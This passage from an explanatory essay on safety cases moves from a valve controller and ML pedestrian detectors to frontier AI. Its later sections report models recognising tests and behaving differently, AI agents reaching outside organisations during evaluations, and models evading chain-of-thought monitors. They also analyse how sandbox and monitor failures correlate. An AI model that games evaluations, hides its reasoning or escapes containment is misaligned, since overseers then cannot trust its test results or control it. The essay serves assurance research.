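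At the end, the assessor writes what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, concluding that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to judge. The assessor also declares that they understand the system and have actively explored doubts, and identifies what evidence could have disproved the case. For the valve controller, that evidence would include the control flow analysis results and the timer log. An assessor who has to name such evidence is less likely to overlook that nobody collected it.

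Bloomfield and Rushby want a record of each accepted doubt in the safety case but don't prescribe a form for it. For the possible loop, a useful entry might contain:

- the doubt, in words specific enough to investigate: "an untested combination of inputs leads into an infinite loop";
- the tool that searched for loops, the version of the program it examined, and its estimated detection probability;
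- the estimated chance of a loop before and after the search, and where the first figure came from;
- the safeguard, how often it failed in trials, and whether it logs each intervention;
- other deficits that depend on the same safeguard;
- who accepted the deficit, on what date, and for which plant;
- the events that would reopen the decision.

The last item matters because an acceptance depends on conditions that may change even if the software doesn't. Hawkins describes writing such conditions into the safety case by marking an operational claim point in the safety argument and linking it to a separate argument about how people run the system. His example is a component whose claimed failure rate depends on how often it is maintained. If maintenance is less frequent than the analysis assumed, the claim is open to challenge even though the design is the same. Some of the evidence for an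 operational argument, such as audit reports and training records, doesn't exist until the system is in use, so any acceptance that relies on it is provisional until then.

For the valve controller, the operational argument could require staff to test the timer every month and read its log. The decision would be reopened if staff missed a test, the program or the timer changed, the controller moved from the fountain to the reactor, another product using the same code hung, or a new deficit depended on the timer. If the developers left the gap open because analysis was too expensive, the decision should also be reopened when a cheaper tool becomes available. A similar entry for the Therac-20's software would have listed the interlocks as a condition, and somebody at AECL might then have asked what would replace them.

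If engineers confirm that a loop caused the first hang in the timer's log, the chance that the program contains one rises from 2.4% to 100%. Each later hang has a 5% chance of getting past the timer, about 40 times the risk that the assessor accepted. The gap has become a known fault, and the developers have to repair the software or make a new case for running it. This first hang is the easiest event to misread, because the timer worked and nobody was hurt, so the plant's staff may count it as a success.

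## The two arguments in safety cases for machine learning and frontier AI

The valve controller's engineers are looking for hangs, which are definite events that the timer can log. They can also use a tool to search the program for loops that never end. Engineers who use machine learning lose most of these advantages because nobody writes the rules the system follows. Instead, developers adjust large sets of numbers in a model until its outputs match a set of examples. The model may then perform well even though nobody can say what it should do in every situation.

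Suppose the developers replaced the valve software with a neural network that takes a camera image of the plant and gives a valve position. A simple network performs the same sequence of calculations on every image, so it can't contain an infinite loop and the old deficit disappears. A reviewer would instead doubt whether the position is right. No tool can search for wrong positions unless somebody has defined the right one for every possible image, and an image may show steam, a ladder or a freshly painted pipe that appeared in none of the training images. More test images would help little if they came from the same camera and month as the training images, because they would probably omit the same things.

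The sensitivity argument also becomes harder to make. If engineers don't know how a network might fail, they can't easily tell which safeguard would catch the error. A second network trained on the same images may fail on the same input as the first, just as both of Ariane 5's inertial units failed on the same value.

### The pedestrian detector

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, applied York's assurance claim points to networks that recognise pedestrians for automated driving. They observe that machine learning attracts developers because a network can learn a task that nobody can specify in detail. Instead of a full specification, they use a contract, which consists of assumptions about the surroundings and a guarantee the network must meet when those assumptions hold. For example, the network must detect pedestrians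 even if street furniture or a stroller partly hides them.

Test evidence then supports the claim through a conditional, which can be simplified to:

*E*(*s*) > target ⇒ P(guarantee met) > required performance

Here *s* is a sample of test inputs and *E*(*s*) is the measured result, such as the share of tests passed. The probability on the right covers all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The confidence argument has to justify the arrow, which is the inference from the measured result to that probability. Burton and colleagues want support for four claims: that the sample could reveal faults, that it represents the real inputs, that the measured result correlates with actual performance, and that the result carries over even where the causes of failure are unknown. The first claim concerns detection probability.

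To examine that claim, they trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs with the pedestrians marked. The network contains feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever the image contains a particular pattern. The team looked for maps that respond mainly to the lower half of the body, then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian and compared the results. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of the box around the pedestrian was higher than its average over the whole image.

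On 383 test images from Munich, the ten listed maps had activation rates between 80% and 85% when the lower body was visible, and between 5% and 25% when it was covered. The rate for one map fell from 84.63% to 5.0%.

Burton and colleagues call this a sensitivity analysis, but it measures how the network responds to a change in the image and is unrelated to York's sensitivity claim. They treat the result as counter-evidence about the test set. A count of missed pedestrians and false alarms doesn't show which parts of the body the network relied on, so a network that relies too much on legs could score well on images where most pedestrians' legs are visible. They therefore reassessed whether the test data could reveal faults in detecting partly hidden people.

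The experiment doesn't show that the network missed anyone. The team chose these maps because they respond to the lower body, so their activity should fall when it is covered. Other maps may respond to heads and shoulders. In one of the masked images the team reproduces, the network still detects the woman, though it also mistakes a road sign for a pedestrian. The team describes the possible fault as an "undue focus" on the lower body, but showing that the focus is undue would require comparing detection rates with and without the mask, and the team doesn't report these rates.

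Their point about test sets holds even without that comparison. They note that a sample can accurately represent the real inputs and still miss rare, critical cases. Suppose, as an invented figure, that pedestrians with hidden legs appeared in one street image in 1,000. A random set of 383 images would have about a 68% chance of containing no such pedestrian, in which case a network that always fails on them could still pass. Test data is also likely to have the same biases as the training data. If the photographers only went out in dry weather, testing on another 10,000 of their photographs would not show how the network performs in the rain.

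### Which doubts can carry a number

A developer can calculate a detection rate from test images, with a margin of error. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, ask how much of the total uncertainty such an estimate covers. They trace the difficulty to a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap grows as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and as the system takes over decisions from people who understood the context.

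They sort the doubts with a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. The pedestrian examples in this table are additions for illustration.

| Level | Source of the uncertainty | Example | What an assessor can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Random noise in the camera | A variance |
| 2 | Limited belief in a claim, given the evidence | A detection rate estimated from 383 images | A probability with a confidence interval |
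| 3 | Incomplete evidence | Too few images taken in rain | Subjective probabilities, or belief with a share left as "unknown" |
| 4 | Unknown structure of the problem | Kinds of street scene nobody has thought of | A ranking at best, and mostly qualitative judgement |

Dow considers a probability measurable only if people know the full range of possible outcomes and the process that generates them. The valve software nearly meets this condition for infinite loops, but an open street does not. More images from the same streets narrow the interval at level 2 but leave levels 3 and 4 unchanged, so a very precise detection rate can give a false impression of how much the developers know.

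York's claim that counter-evidence is unlikely (CC5) therefore needs a numerical estimate for some doubts and a reasoned judgement for others. Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument combines the two, and that developers should keep refining it after the system goes into use, when they may be able to observe evidence about doubts at the higher levels.

### A safety case for misuse in cyberattacks

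Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which people can ask to do almost anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for these models as nascent. The most detailed attempt to measure confidence in such a safety case is *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). It uses Assurance 2.0, the method that requires safety case authors to answer every doubt or consciously accept it as small.

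Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. Developers can also make a control argument, which claims that the model has the ability but safeguards prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model could cause the harm but won't. An inability argument depends heavily on tests that found no dangerous ability, so it resembles York's counter-evidence argument. A control argument is closer to the sensitivity argument.

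The top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One branch covers known kinds of attack, and developers can support it with test results, such as the model scoring no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline. The other covers novel attacks, which nobody can test for because nobody knows what they are. Barrett and colleagues added hypothetical details to that branch. The developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. It also claims that no such attack would cause more than $1 billion of harm in that time.

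So the branch that is supposed to show "no risk of novel cyberattacks" is actually an argument that the harm would be limited. The evidence for the $1 billion figure is that no past novel attack caused a larger loss in the seven days after its detection. People carried out those attacks without such a model, so the record may be as poor a guide to attacks made with one as Ariane 4's flights were to Ariane 5. It also leaves out losses before detection, which would be most of the harm from an attack that ran unnoticed for three months. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the fragment is a strong argument, and they note that it considers only financial harm.

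They examine two defeaters in detail. One is that executives may not follow the emergency protocol under commercial pressure, even if it worked in a drill. The other is that monitoring may fail to detect an attack within a day. They think the second is quite likely to be justified, since attackers work hard to stay hidden and have exploited some vulnerabilities undetected for long periods. A significant doubt of this kind would defeat the safety case. To see how the method treats a residual doubt, they assume that monitoring would find every attack but sometimes late.

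Assurance 2.0 then requires an estimate of the risk from late detection, which leads Barrett and colleagues to an impasse. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, but assessors can't accept a doubt about the monitoring without estimating how likely and harmful those attacks are. Barrett and colleagues expect the problem to recur for other harms. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability of targeted people and systems to withstand attacks. They also propose a category of "contextual doubt" for external conditions the developer can't control.

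#### What the numbers came to

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence for the shutdown claim gives 60% confidence in detection within a day, 90% in revising the safety case on time and 80% in the shutdown. Multiplying these gives 43%. Doubts about four side-claims, such as the claim that one step follows the next without delay, reduce the product to about 20%. Adding the doubts instead gives a total above 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero.

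Multiplying makes sense here because the shutdown is on time only if every step works. The steps may not be independent, since they could depend on the same team and budget. That could raise the result, but never above 60%, the confidence in the weakest step. Adding the doubts instead gives a minimum that is valid however the claims are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they say that this calculation also assumes independence.

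Reaching 95% confidence in this fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. By the same arithmetic, a full safety case with 100 such components would require about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attacks and executives' decisions. They also point out that a more thorough case can score lower, because each added claim brings some doubt.

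They separately estimated how likely each of the template's own eight defeaters is to be justified. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, gave each an expert role such as economist or policy analyst, and let the copies revise their estimates over up to five rounds. Seven defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%, including the concerns that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that evaluators may bias the tests under pressure (66%). The eighth, that models scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities, received 19%.

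Taken at face value, the highest figure alone means there is at most a 27% chance that all eight doubts are unjustified. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts. They take the small spread between ten repeated runs (four to seven percentage points) as a sign that the method is reproducible. But all 50 "experts" are copies of one model with the same training data, so they may all make the same mistake. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasting community. Many of the questions on which the two differed most concerned fast-changing political or organisational matters. The model that produced the estimate for scheming had knowledge only up to October 2023, before most of the evidence on scheming existed.

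Barrett and colleagues conclude that the process improves a safety case even though the numbers are hard to trust. Practitioners also seem to distrust the numbers. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 interviewees had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

They thought an inability argument might be enough for the models of their time, but it is no longer available for some newer ones. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) from the system card, OpenAI's report on the models' tests and safeguards. The developer of such a model has to argue that the model won't misuse its abilities, or that safeguards would limit the damage.

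### What could the developers' tests have found?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and graders reward the better attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted. A developer who can't predict that complexity can't list every hazard, so a report that tests found nothing covers only the hazards somebody thought to test for.

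*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, so the earlier clean results had provided almost no evidence that those failures were absent. OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and better monitoring.

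A developer could use such episodes to roughly estimate detection probability by listing the types of failure that appeared after earlier releases and counting how many the tests had found beforehand. If the tests had found 12 of 20, the estimate would be 60%. This would probably be too high, because the list omits failures nobody has noticed yet.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models, partly to complement its own safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine. They concern "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

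- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The list is a better counter-evidence argument than most. The claims about evaluations and internal use both amount to "we looked and found none". The claim about detectable reasoning supplies Walton's required premise, that people would know if the thing existed. The claim about training gives a separate reason to think subversion unlikely, as the fixed limits on the four loops do for the valve software. If Apollo can't support the claim about detectable reasoning, the clean records from evaluations and internal use are much weaker evidence.

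Access also affects what the assessors can find. Apollo's six-person team has four months. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo has said it will publish a list of the questions it could not assess, which readers will need as much as its findings.

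#### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Valve software can't distinguish a test from a real demand, but a language model can detect clues such as a company name that looks invented or a temptation that is suspiciously convenient.

Developers report a good deal of evaluation awareness in their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which are "not always verbalized" in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. OpenAI's card reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

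The effect on a clean test result can be large. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to misbehave. If it does, it misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. The developers run 500 independent tests and find no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 500 tests would reveal the tendency | Probability of the tendency after finding nothing |
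|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 39% | 13% |
| 99% | 5% | 19% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

The developers can't read the first column directly from the model's written reasoning, because the count would miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

The same calculation applies to comparisons between models. According to its card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. If the newer model recognises more of the tests, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment than it was for the older model. Mowshowitz goes further and reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

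The table assumes the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Recognising a test may make no difference, or may even make the model behave worse. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety"; RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports on an OpenAI article about this problem. In one OpenAI study, models that scored higher on "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how somebody will judge the work, heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. For that behaviour, the tests made the models look worse than they were. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each kind of behaviour instead of assuming its direction.

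The developers can make tests more realistic or compare test results with real use. OpenAI recommends more realistic tests, according to the same report. It also has AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the agents' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in practice. The developers could also train a copy of the model to misbehave in a known way and check whether their tests expose it, much as the valve engineers planted loops in a copy of their program. That would give a usable detection probability only if the planted tendency resembled one that arises by accident.

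The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI, in its September guidelines, asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is a sensible condition on CC5, because it limits how far the detection probability may fall before developers stop relying on clean results. But if the threshold counts only verbalised awareness, a model that recognises tests without saying so in its written reasoning would pass.

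### When other safeguards are supposed to limit the harm

If tests can't show that misbehaviour is unlikely, developers can argue that it would do little damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and says that if one fails, others help to prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. This is close to York's sensitivity argument, but York would have the author name a specific doubt and show how much of the argument would still hold if that doubt proved true. A general description of layers doesn't show which layer would catch which failure.

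The layers include sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach, and monitors that examine its reasoning and actions. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real outside organisations during evaluations in 2026. OpenAI now says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

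Like the valve controller's timer, a monitor adds the most protection if it fails for different reasons than the system it backs up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sandbox fails in one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one attempt in 20. Over 10,000 attempts, the developer should expect about five unseen escapes if the failures are independent, but about 100 if every attempt sophisticated enough to defeat the sandbox also evades the monitor.

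There is some reason to expect related failures, because a more capable model may be better both at finding holes in a sandbox and at hiding its intentions. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, so a model that leaves out its plan to cheat is harder to catch. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Leaving plans out of the chain of thought could weaken both Apollo's evidence about internal use and OpenAI's protection against an escape. An author who relies on the monitor under both CC5 and CC6 therefore has to treat its failure as one event that damages both arguments.

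OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is much better evidence than a sandbox's record in ordinary use, when perhaps no model tried to escape. How much better depends on how hard the models tried, and a model that recognises the exercise might hold back. A reviewer would want to know how many attempts the teams made, how many known weaknesses they found, and whether the monitors caught the attempts that got past the sandbox.

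The September guidelines also call for a monitor with high recall, meaning it detects a large share of real incidents. It should be able to alert a person and pause the run automatically, and developers should store the agents' records where nobody can alter them. The valve controller's timer similarly had to act in time and leave a log. Because no agent can edit the records, engineers who learn of a new kind of failure can check old runs to see whether it had already happened.

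These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the argument changes once people use the model. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how the model will behave, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to real work. A model that handles a customer's files can't stay in a sealed environment, so the safety case depends more on the claim that the model is unlikely to misbehave. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.
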